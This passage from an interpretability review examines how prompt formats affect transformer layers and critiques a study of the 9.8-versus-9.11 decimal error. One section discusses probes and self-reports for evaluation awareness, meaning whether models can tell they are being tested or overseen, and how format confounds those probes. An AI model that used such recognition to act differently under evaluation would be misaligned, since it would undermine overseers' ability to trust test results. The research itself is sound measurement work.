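While these distances fell in the late layers, the KL divergence between the readouts kept rising. In Qwen, the median rank of the KL values (0 for the smallest, 1 for the largest) was 0.14 in the early layers, 0.53 in the middle layers and 0.89 in the late layers. A search for the layer with the largest difference would therefore pick one in the middle of the network if it used angle and one at the end if it used KL.

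Cosine distance and KL divergence can disagree because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect the softmax, but it can change the angle between two logit vectors. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the logits at a middle layer are (1, 0) for one sentence and (0, 1) for the other, while at a late layer they are (10, 6) and (6, 10). The cosine distance falls from 1 to 0.12 because the late vectors share a large component. The KL divergence rises from 0.46 to 3.86 nats because the gap between the two logits in each vector has grown from 1 to 4.

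The results for the two larger models fit this explanation. Scott and colleagues also computed the cosine distance between the logits. From the middle to the late layers, it fell from 0.65 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen. The angles shrank both before and after the unembedding, so the softmax must produce the opposite trend in KL. But in GPT-2, the distance between the logits kept rising.

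The late vectors still carried the information that makes the predictions differ. Scott and colleagues moved a vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. With late-layer vectors, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the source sentence, compared with 23–34% for early-layer vectors. A high match is almost guaranteed near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the prediction, but the result still shows that a smaller angle didn't mean lost information.

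The sentence pairs limit what can be learned about word meanings from the distances. The list of pairs used for all three models includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These models process text from left to right, and the two sentences are identical up to "pen". If the measurements were taken at the ambiguous word, as the paper states, the vectors for this pair must be identical at every layer. In other pairs, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and a sentence about depositing money, the words that settle the meaning also come after the ambiguous word, so any difference at "bank" reflects the words before it. Comparisons of prompt formats usually avoid this problem by measuring at the last position, after all the wrapping.

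### Why some KL profiles end high and others low

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found a KL profile that falls at the end. They paired ordinary prompts with near-gibberish ones that lead to similar output. For example, a request for a book website's address was paired with a string beginning "onas books auored A gateway URL". An algorithm finds such strings by repeatedly replacing tokens, searching for changes that bring the probabilities of sampled continuations closer to those under the ordinary prompt.

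Melamed and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last position and computed the KL divergence between the two prompts at each layer. In instruction-tuned models, the divergence was low in the early layers, rose gradually through the middle and fell sharply in the last few. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, it was higher in the early layers but also fell sharply in the last few. The open models they tested had at most three billion parameters.

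Scott and colleagues kept only prompt pairs with clearly different final predictions, whereas Melamed and colleagues searched for pairs with similar output and discarded those whose divergence over whole continuations was above 10. Since the last reading is the model's own prediction, these choices largely determined how each study's profile ended.

The same thing would happen in a study of formats. Suppose a researcher collects questions that a model answers correctly after "Answer:" and wrongly after "A:". If the researcher measures the KL where the two answers differ, it must be high at the last layer. For questions with the same confident answer in both formats, the KL will be low at the last layer, even if the profiles for the two sets of questions were identical up to the last few layers. A high KL at the last layer shows only that the predictions differ, not that the model separates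 the formats late.

The shape of the KL curve before the final layer is more informative, but it is easy to overread. Melamed and colleagues say that the later layers align the two kinds of prompt. That may be right, but KL can also fall at a layer that treats both prompts identically, and the logit lens may have exaggerated the divergence in the middle layers.

Even when the outputs were similar, a linear classifier at each layer could separate gibberish from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, using only a few entries of the vector. Melamed and colleagues then set the most distinctive entries to zero. In most layers, this disturbed the model's predictions about as much for ordinary prompts as for gibberish, so the entries that best identified gibberish were no more important for processing it than for processing ordinary text.

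It is also unclear what those entries represented. The gibberish contained more tokens that are rare in training data, so a probe could have separated the prompts by token frequency.

### Format, topic and purpose

Two prompts rarely differ in format alone. A bare exam question and a chat message may also differ in topic, length, tone and apparent purpose. If their vectors separate at some layer, any of these differences could be the cause.

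Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested how easily sensitivity to a prompt's format can be mistaken for recognition of its purpose. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate test questions from ordinary requests, and took high accuracy as evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. But test questions usually have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, that ordinary requests lack, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

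Devbunova's two-by-two design varies format (benchmark-style or casual) and context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use). Earlier studies compared two of the four resulting prompt sets, benchmark questions and casual requests from ShareGPT (a collection of chatbot conversations). For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. The evaluation prompts in casual format are opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning.

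The first probe learned only from benchmark questions and casual requests, which Devbunova had matched in length. A second probe learned from all four sets. The table shows how often each classified a prompt as evaluation, using the last-position vector at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Format | Context | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
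| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten requests | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue-test lines | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual requests | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the probe trained on two sets, changing the format while keeping the context moves the result by 98.8 points for evaluation prompts and 94.5 points for deployment prompts. Changing the context while keeping the format moves it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and not at all in casual format. The probe had learned to recognise benchmark layout. When DeepSeek rewrote the requests in an academic style without that layout, almost none of them counted as evaluation, so tone wasn't the cue.

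Small details of the layout also affected the probe's classifications. At first, DeepSeek had filled in answers in some of the multiple-choice rewrites, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94–95% as evaluation.

The probe trained on two sets had nearly the same error rate at different depths, misclassifying 94.3% of the rewritten requests at layer 8 and 94.6% at layer 31. Because it made the same mistake throughout, high accuracy at every layer would have been misleading as evidence of evaluation awareness. Such a flat profile also doesn't identify the layer where the model first distinguishes the prompts.

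Devbunova concludes that probes can find a signal of evaluation context once training separates it from format. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the probe's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually divide four distinct clusters into any two pairs, so the probe could have learned which collections were labelled as evaluation without detecting the prompts' purpose. The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely, because the opening line of a dialogue, taken out of its test, gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. A fairer test would use a collection the probe had never seen.

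The same confusion affects models' own answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset and scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but fell to 0.491 on this dataset because it classified prompts by their format.

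Nayan and colleagues also found that a probe can keep working when the model's own answers become less accurate. They reworded questions that test whether a model can tell if it is under its developer's oversight. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% on the reworded questions, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Across models, the strength of the probe signal did not correlate significantly with how well the models' own answers separated evaluation from deployment. In the typical model, probes worked best 46% of the way through the network, but this depth doesn't show where a model determines its answer.

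A comparison of prompt formats can use the same two-by-two design. Putting every question in both formats keeps the topic fixed. Purpose is harder to control because a format can suggest one. For example, the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" may make a prompt look like an exam. Researchers can pair each format with each of two stated purposes, such as marking an exam and helping a customer, and check whether the model distinguishes the formats at the same layer for both purposes. If they use a probe, they should test it on templates and questions that were not in its training data, because a probe trained only on "Q:" and "Question:" may detect only those two labels.

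## The decimal comparison study: four methods, four layers

Sandoval tried to trace the error on "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the first sign of trouble to the wrong answer. The study used several of the measurements described so far on a single question, and they pointed to different layers:

| Method | Layer | Result at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 6 | Largest difference between formats in a layer's direct contribution |
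| Sparse autoencoder features | 7 | Fewest features in common (10%); the most, 80%, are at layer 10 |
| Patching attention output | 10 | The only layer where the patch corrected the answer |
| Logit lens | 25 | The probability of "9" separates |

The model answers correctly in the plain format, which uses "Answer:", but incorrectly in the Q&A format, which uses "Q:" and "A:". The formats differ in their opening label, their closing label and a line break. Sandoval didn't vary these separately, so the study can't show which of them causes the error.

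### Layer 25: the first word of the reply

Sandoval began with the logit lens. Up to layer 24, the readings in the two formats looked similarly uncertain. At layer 25, "9" became the top token in the plain format with a probability of 22.2%. In the Q&A format, "both" led with 36.5%, and "9" had 0.3%. A figure caption gives the plain-format probability as 0.585, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either number is far above 0.3%, so the readings do differ, but the size of the difference is unclear.

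It's also unclear how the difference relates to the answer. Both numbers start with "9", so the model chooses between them only after the decimal point, but the lens reading comes from before the reply starts. At that point, the plain format was leading toward a number and the Q&A format toward the word "both", which doesn't show a preference for 9.8 over 9.11. An appendix describes the typical wrong reply as "9.11 is bigger". If the Q&A reply begins that way, "9" must become the most probable token in that format too by the last layer, and much of the separation at layer 25 must disappear.

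Sandoval calls layer 25 the point where the error becomes irreversible, but asks whether it is the cause or only where the symptoms first become visible. To find out, Sandoval replaced the full activations of layers between 20 and 30 in the failing run with those from the working run. The model then produced strings such as "://://php". Sandoval concludes that the two formats use incompatible representations. The test doesn't answer the question about layer 25, because such output doesn't reveal which number the model would have chosen.

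### Layer 10: the patch that changed the answer

A narrower intervention worked, in which Sandoval replaced only the output of the attention sublayer and let the MLP process the result as usual. Patching the plain format's attention output into the Q&A run at layer 10 produced the right answer in all 1,000 runs. Patching layers 6–9 left the answer wrong or made it ambiguous, and patching layers 11–28 left it wrong. The reverse patch at layer 10, from the Q&A run into the plain one, produced the error every time.

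This is the study's best evidence about causes, because the answer itself changed, in both directions. But the patch probably put the plain format's activations on the wrong tokens. The prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval patched the positions that exist in both, counting from the start. If "Q" and its colon are separate tokens, they shift the question two positions later. The activation from the "11" of 9.11 in the plain prompt then goes to the "9" of 9.11 in the Q&A prompt, and the activation from the plain prompt's final colon goes to the Q&A prompt's question mark. The last two tokens of the Q&A prompt, "A" and the colon, aren't patched, although the model predicts the first word of its reply from that colon.

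A patch like this can still change the answer, since later attention layers can carry its effects to the last position. But it mixes the effect of the format with the effect of moving activations to the wrong words. The same misalignment might explain the gibberish from patching whole layers, even if the formats are compatible.

The paper also describes two different interventions as if they were one. According to the main text, Sandoval replaced the attention output, but an appendix describes replacing the attention weights. Replacing the weights would recombine value vectors from the Q&A prompt, whereas replacing the output would bring in vectors from the other prompt. If replacing the weights alone corrected the error, the error would lie in where the heads attend, which is a much more specific finding.

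### Which heads does the repair need?

Sandoval then asked which of layer 10's 32 heads the repair requires, and reports that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. Seven or fewer always failed, and no combination of odd-numbered heads helped. Replacing part of the attention pattern worked only when that part was at least 60%.

The head result would be remarkable, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping heads 0 and 1 and their weights would leave the model's outputs unchanged but break the rule about even numbers. If 16 of the 32 heads could repair the answer and training had placed them at random, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones would be about 1 in 600 million. An error in the code seems a more likely explanation.

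The paper also contradicts itself about the heads. Its introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset succeeds even partially. One figure shows each even-numbered head succeeding on its own in 100% of runs, while the panel beside it shows complete failure with fewer than eight heads.

The paper's computing figures are also inconsistent. Sandoval describes testing every combination of one to sixteen heads in each of the two groups, with 50 runs per combination, which makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.5 million runs. In the appendix, Sandoval reports that all the experiments took four to five hours on a single GPU, processing one prompt at a time. That would require more than 360 runs a second. Elsewhere, Sandoval gives the total as just over 3,000 trials.

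Sandoval explains the threshold of eight by saying that a correct comparison needs five particular features, and that each even head contributes to two or three of them. But if one head is enough to activate a feature, five well-chosen heads would cover all five, so some groups of fewer than eight should have worked. The explanation requires several heads to act together to activate each feature, which the paper doesn't show.

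### A difference that had no effect

Sandoval's first hypothesis was that labels and special markers take attention away from the numbers. The measurements seemed to support it. In the failing formats, these format tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output, compared with 59.4% in the working format. But when Sandoval set their share to values between 40% and 60%, the error stayed. This range includes the working format's own share, so lowering the share to a normal level wasn't enough to correct the answer. (The paper doesn't report the opposite test, raising the share in the working format to 75.6%.)

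Sandoval concludes that the difference in shares is a symptom rather than a cause. The difference occurred at layer 10, where patching worked, so even at a layer that affects the answer, a clear difference between formats may play no part in producing it.

Head 27 is a similar case. Its attention differed between the formats by 36.7%, more than that of any other head in layer 10. But it is odd-numbered, and by Sandoval's own account odd-numbered heads can't help repair the answer.

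### Layers 7 and 10: shared features

Sandoval also compared the formats using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. The directions are called features, and researchers label them by looking at the text that activates them. The kind used here computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f + c,$$

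where $h$ is the stream vector, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest activities to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Sandoval used Llama Scope, a published set of autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer, and gives $k$ as 50.

The comparison covered the 20 most active features in each format. The correct and incorrect runs shared 2 of the 20 (10%) at layer 7 and 16 (80%) at layer 10. Sandoval describes this as separation followed by "re-entanglement" and argues that the formats become similar enough at layer 10 for a patch to work.

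Layer 31 has the same 80% overlap as layer 10, but the patching tests stopped at layer 30. The table of overlaps covers only six layers and leaves out layers 9 and 11, the neighbours where patching failed. The study also has no baseline for how many of the top 20 features two harmless rewordings would share. Overlap ignores activation strength, so two formats could share all 20 features and still activate them very differently.

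Sandoval does compare activation strength for two features, numbers 25523 and 22441, which were 1.53 and 1.64 times as active in the failing format. The main text describes them as detectors of the Q&A format at layer 10. The appendix gives almost identical ratios for the same two numbers, but at layer 13, and describes the features as numerical. Layer names in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such features, indicate that Llama Scope has a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 25523 at layer 10 is unrelated to feature 25523 at layer 13. Two matching ratios would be an odd coincidence, so one of the layer numbers is probably wrong. Neuronpedia also lists these dictionaries under the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but Sandoval applied them to the instruction-tuned version, where they may describe the vectors less accurately.

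### Layer 6 and the claim of early format detection

Sandoval presents the evidence for layer 6 in two sentences. The layer's direct contribution to the logits differed more between the formats than any other layer's, with a KL divergence of 2.499. Sandoval infers from this that the model detects the format early, and the passage's heading uses the phrase "first hint of divergence" for layer 6.

But the layer with the largest difference isn't necessarily the first layer where the formats differ. The paper gives no values for the other layers, so the KL at layer 5 could have been 2.4 or 0.1. The formats must already differ after the first attention sublayer, six layers earlier in Sandoval's numbering.

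The KL of 2.499 is hard to interpret because Sandoval doesn't say which two distributions it compares, at which token position or in which direction, or whether the failing format was the Q&A prompt or the chat template. If it is a contribution KL, as it probably is, 2.499 is surprisingly large. Early layers usually write small vectors compared with the final stream, so dividing by the final scale would make both distributions nearly flat and the KL close to zero. Sandoval may have normalised layer 6's output on its own, which would magnify small differences. There is also no baseline from harmless rewordings, so we can't tell whether 2.499 reflects the format or the ordinary effect of changing a few tokens.

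Direct attribution is also the wrong method for finding a format detector, because a detector would affect the output through later layers, and direct attribution leaves out these indirect effects. A layer could identify the format perfectly and still have a contribution KL of zero. A large contribution KL could also come from a layer that is only responding to a difference an earlier layer wrote.

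The patching sweep included layer 6, and replacing its attention output didn't correct the answer. This result doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't rule out format detection at layer 6 either, because later layers could still read the labels in the prompt. Sandoval didn't test whether making layer 6's output the same in both formats would shrink the differences at layers 7, 10 and 25, as the claim predicts.

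### One sequence or four separate findings

Sandoval combines the results into a sequence in which early layers detect the format and the representations separate around layer 7. At layer 10 the representations come back together, with some features amplified. At layer 25, individual neurons act as switches that determine the answer. One is five times as active for the correct answer, and another is four times as active for the wrong one. At layer 29, the failing format reduces a feature that Sandoval associates with correct reasoning from 19.0 to 6.8.

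All four findings could be correct without the layers forming this sequence, because no finding implies another. Layer 6 could be where the formats' direct contributions differ most, and layer 7 where their most active features differ most. Layer 10 could be the only layer where changing the attention output is enough to correct the answer, and layer 25 the first where the logit lens shows different opening words. The patch at layer 10 might even supply the comparison anew, so that it would work regardless of what layers 6 and 7 had done.

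The sequence needs evidence that each stage leads to the next. A simple check would be to run the logit lens on the patched model. If the patch at layer 10 raised the probability of "9" at layer 25 to its value in the plain format, the two results would at least belong to the same process. Sandoval doesn't report this check. It is also unclear when the error becomes fixed, since layer 25 is supposed to be the point of no return, but attention patches had already stopped working at layer 11.

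### Repeated runs and missing replications

All the success rates come from runs at temperature zero, with fixed random seeds and one prompt at a time, so a thousand runs of one prompt should repeat the same computation. But the paper calculates its 95% confidence interval for the repair, 99.7% to 100%, as if the runs were independent trials.

Some of the reported rates aren't possible under these settings. The chat template's 95% error rate in the main text can't come from identical runs, which would give 0% or 100%. In an appendix on other models, Sandoval reports error rates of 95%, 85%, 25% and 5% from ten runs per model, but ten runs can produce only multiples of 10%.

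One appendix prints the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the simple format that works, although the main text reports that this prompt always fails. This may be a copying error, since a later list of templates matches the main text. But another appendix describes patching from the simple format into the chat format, not the Q&A format, so it is unclear which pair of prompts each result applies to.

No published replication or critique of the study is known. Sandoval posted the only known version on 26 August 2025. It links to code at an anonymous address, but the links to the saved activations and an online demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". Sandoval's university, NYU Tandon, repeated the findings in a news item, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, which describes a 60% improvement in accuracy. The paper doesn't report that improvement.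 Its 60% figure is the share of the attention pattern that the patch had to replace.

### Other explanations of the error

Sandoval tested five pairs of decimals, and the results limit what any explanation can claim:

| Pair | Plain format | Q&A format | Q&A format after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
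| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

The paper reports that the intervention succeeded for 80% of the pairs, which is true only if the three pairs that never failed count as successes. The patch repaired one of the two pairs that did fail.

The most common explanation is that the model treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization: "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares the last tokens. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. But this rule would give the wrong answer for all five of Sandoval's pairs, and Llama got three of them right in both formats. The rule also can't explain why the format matters, because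 the numbers have the same tokens in each format.

Sandoval starts from a related finding by Levy and Geva (2024). In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, they used probes and interventions and found that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of by value. This may make comparisons harder, but it doesn't by itself lead to the wrong answer here. Comparing 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit gives the right answer, because 8 is greater than 1 in the first decimal place.

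*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of numbers are and found that they mix two readings of the digits, as a number and as a string of characters. Stating whether the digits were a number or a string reduced the mixing but didn't eliminate it. A label such as "Q:" might also shift the balance between the two readings, which could help explain the role of format, but the study used whole numbers and didn't test question labels.

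Another explanation is that the model may associate "9.11" with something other than a decimal. The research organisation Transluce studied the same error in 2024 with Monitor, its tool for inspecting and adjusting individual neurons. According to Sandoval, Transluce found neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and turning them down reduced the error rate by 21%. An association with the attacks would explain why 9.11 is a special case, but not why the model also fails on 10.11. If the model were reading the numbers as verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, it should also fail on 8.7 and 8.12, which it got right.

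Sandoval used Monitor's code to compare neurons that respond to "9.11" in the plain and chat formats. Their activity was similar in both, with the most active neuron at 1.68 in the plain format and 1.80 in the chat format. Sandoval also tried pushing eight neurons toward their plain-format values, but this never corrected the answer. That failure is weak evidence against Transluce's explanation, because Sandoval chose the eight for being more active in the chat format, not for their connection to dates or verses. But neurons that respond almost equally in both formats can't easily explain why only one format leads to the error.

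The model might also make the right comparison and then fail to use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe read the right comparison from the model's internal vectors 94.8% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 55.1% of the time. Sandoval didn't use such a probe, so we don't know whether the Q&A prompt disrupts the comparison or only the answer. Yuchi and colleagues also used "Q:" and "A:" labels, and they report that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. If that result includes Llama with these labels, the labels don't disrupt comparisons in general.

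*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compares whole numbers. The prompts asked for the maximum of two numbers. One head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where twelve MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare them. Hindupur and colleagues changed only the numbers between prompts, which avoids Sandoval's problem with shifted positions. They found a single copying head, whereas Sandoval found eight interchangeable even-numbered heads, but the models and tasks also differ.

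If Llama also compares the numbers at the position of the second number, only the opening "Q:" in Sandoval's formats could affect the comparison. The line break and the closing label come later in the prompt, so they could affect only what the model does with the result.

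## Why an early or late layer may not be a causal stage

Sandoval's account of the decimal error depends on a common inference. Layer 6's direct contribution differed most between the formats, so layer 6 detects the format, and this detection starts the process that leads to the wrong answer. The inference makes three claims:

1. On some measurement, the formats differ first, or most, at layer $k$.
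2. Layer $k$ detects the format, so its own computation responds to the format in a way that later layers can use.
3. Layer $k$ causes the different answer, so the answers would agree if the layer had computed the same thing in both formats.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Even the third claim is limited, because the formats already differ in their tokens before the first layer. At best, researchers can find the layer that turns a difference with no effect on the answer into one that changes it.

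### Early layers and contributions that disappear

Early layers affect the prediction mostly through later ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They computed each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most probable token, which is what DLA measures. They computed its total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and running the later layers on the result. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

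A small direct contribution to the logits isn't evidence that an early layer has no causal role. But a large total effect doesn't prove that the layer causes a difference between formats, because the model may need the layer equally in both. When Belrose and colleagues deleted layers one at a time, only the first was crucial.

DLA can also make the opposite mistake and credit a component with a large contribution that later layers remove. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio

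$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the stream contains the whole output and 0 if it contains none. For L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0), the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together typically removed 90.7% of L0H2's output.

Janiak and colleagues checked that these heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the stream the heads used to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on that output.

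DLA counts the original output and its removal as separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions to the margin between the model's two most probable tokens. The two had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. This is less than 90.7%, probably in part because the margin reflects only the part of the output that separates the two tokens.

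They also wrote four prompts on which DLA attributed a sizeable contribution to L0H2. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model gave "bottom" a higher probability than "top". The continuations of the other three were "State" after "Michigan", two underscores in Python code, and "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist". The researchers then replaced the head's input with unrelated text from 300 different passages. L0H2's contribution hardly changed, so the contribution couldn't have come from information in the prompt. In the same test, the contributions of the heads with the largest direct effects on these prompts changed sharply.

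This example involved one head in a small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the four target words because those words matched the head's output. The study shows that DLA can mislead in this way, but not how often it does. Comparing formats avoids part of the problem, because a contribution that is the same in both cancels, apart from differences in scale.

Erasure still matters if the head writes different amounts in the two formats. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin in format A and nothing in format B, and later heads remove 1.8 in A. The formats differ by 2.0 at the head's layer, but only 0.2 reaches the output. The layer may well detect the format, but this direct contribution can't explain a large gap between the answers. The layer could cause the gap indirectly if another layer used its output before the erasure.

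Partial erasure seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's output with the next layer's on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's output. The second layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others.

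Prompt formats contain many of the tokens with the most of these corrections. In Llama-3.1-8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Colons, brackets and the words "user" and "assistant" also had high counts. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly, which suggests a direct response. But they didn't compare formats, so the corrections may remove something both formats share without changing how they differ.

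A simpler kind of cancellation occurs in models that use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. A token's embedding then has a large dot product with its own unembedding column, so DLA shows a large initial contribution to the logit for repeating the prompt's last token. In Gemma 2B, the first attention sublayer cancels this with a negative contribution of about the same size.

If one format ends in a colon and the other in a line break, the embedding might add 20 to the colon's logit in the first format and 20 to the line break's logit in the second. The contribution KL for the embedding would be about 20 nats, even if the next sublayer cancelled both additions. The second claim therefore doesn't follow from the first, because the large difference reflects only that the prompts end in different tokens.

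### Late layers that reveal, copy or suppress

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found a layer where two kinds of prompt appeared to separate suddenly. The researchers gave models up to 40 examples, with labels that were either all correct or all wrong, followed by a new text to classify. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy after each layer. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, the accuracies for the two kinds of prompt were similar in early layers and diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

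Halawi and colleagues call such a point a critical layer, which they define as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. The wrong labels are in the prompt from the start, so the vectors at those labels differ starting at the embedding. By the critical layer, the labels have begun to affect the reading at the last position, but earlier layers may already have processed them differently.

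The study does provide causal evidence about the layers that follow. GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong labels was 37.4%. Halawi and colleagues found that disabling the attention heads after layer 16 raised it to 47.6%, while disabling the MLPs in those layers raised it only to 38.0%. They also identified five late heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across 14 datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed 15.1% of the gap.

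These late heads therefore cause part of the difference, but most of the gap remained without them. They also depend on earlier layers, because a head can copy the label of a similar example only if those layers have supplied information about which examples are similar.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* found an even later separation when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told not to use a certain word. Among prompts where the word would have been very likely without the instruction, the instruction lowered the word's final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model later obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it disobeyed. The logit lens showed the two groups separating only in layers 22–27.

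Direct logit attribution (DLA) pointed to the same part of the network. In layer 27, the last one, the MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. These results do not establish that the model first takes account of the instruction in these layers.

The researcher replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with the stream from a run without the instruction. Patches in layers 0–17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. But the instruction's own tokens remained in the prompt, so later layers could still read it. The model may have processed the instruction at those tokens long before it affected the last position, so the patching results don't show that processing began after layer 17.

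The largest effect is also weak evidence about what layer 27 does. In cases where the model had obeyed, patching after layer 27 raised the word's probability by 0.38. But the model makes its prediction directly from the patched vector, so the patch must reproduce the output without the instruction, whatever layer 27 does. The rise of 0.24 after layer 26 is more informative because it shows that much of the instruction's effect is in the stream by then, though it doesn't show which layer put it there.

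A late layer's contribution can differ more between formats than any other layer's, even while that layer reduces the formats' disagreement. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less when earlier layers promote that token less. Suppose the margin before the last MLP is 4 in format A and −2 in format B, and the MLP halves the margin. It contributes −2 in A and +1 in B, a difference of 3, and the final margins are 2 and −1. A ranking by absolute difference could put this MLP first, even though it reduces the gap between the margins from 6 to 3.

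### Crossing early and late layers

To test how far late layers depend on earlier ones, Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, built hybrids of a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Both models received the same text up to the first point where their most likely next tokens differed. Zhou then passed the residual stream from one model's early layers into the other's late layers, switching models at about 60% of the depth.

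Let $Y(U, L)$ be the margin of the fine-tuned model's preferred token over the base model's, with early layers $U$ and late layers $L$. With $B$ for base and $D$ for descendant, replacing the late layers has the effect

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

The interaction $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$ measures how much more the new late layers achieve with input from their own early layers.

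Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's added 0.759 logits to the margin when the early layers came from the base model and 2.439 when they came from the tuned model. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, was 1.680 logits (95% interval 1.603 to 1.757), so about 69% of the late layers' effect in the tuned model depended on changes to earlier layers. The replacement made the tuned model's token the most probable in 22.3% of cases with the base model's early layers and 51.3% with the tuned model's.

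A researcher who swapped only the tuned model's late layers would have found the full 2.439 and could have attributed all of it to those layers.

In one counterexample, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, worked just as well with the base model's early layers as with their own. On mathematical prompts, they added 3.430 logits with the base model's early layers and 3.275 with their own. A large late effect can therefore depend heavily on earlier computation or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from its size.

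Zhou also varied how prompts requested an output format. Copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. Some copies learned to follow ordinary instructions, and others learned invented codes such as "DAX" for the same replies. Using codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The same output behaviour can thus depend on early layers to very different degrees. (In Llama, two of the three copies trained on codes still had a negative interaction, so the result is about the increase, not the sign.)

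The main results come from tokens where the two versions disagree, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for an average token. The interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The hybrids are also artificial, since no model runs this way in normal use.

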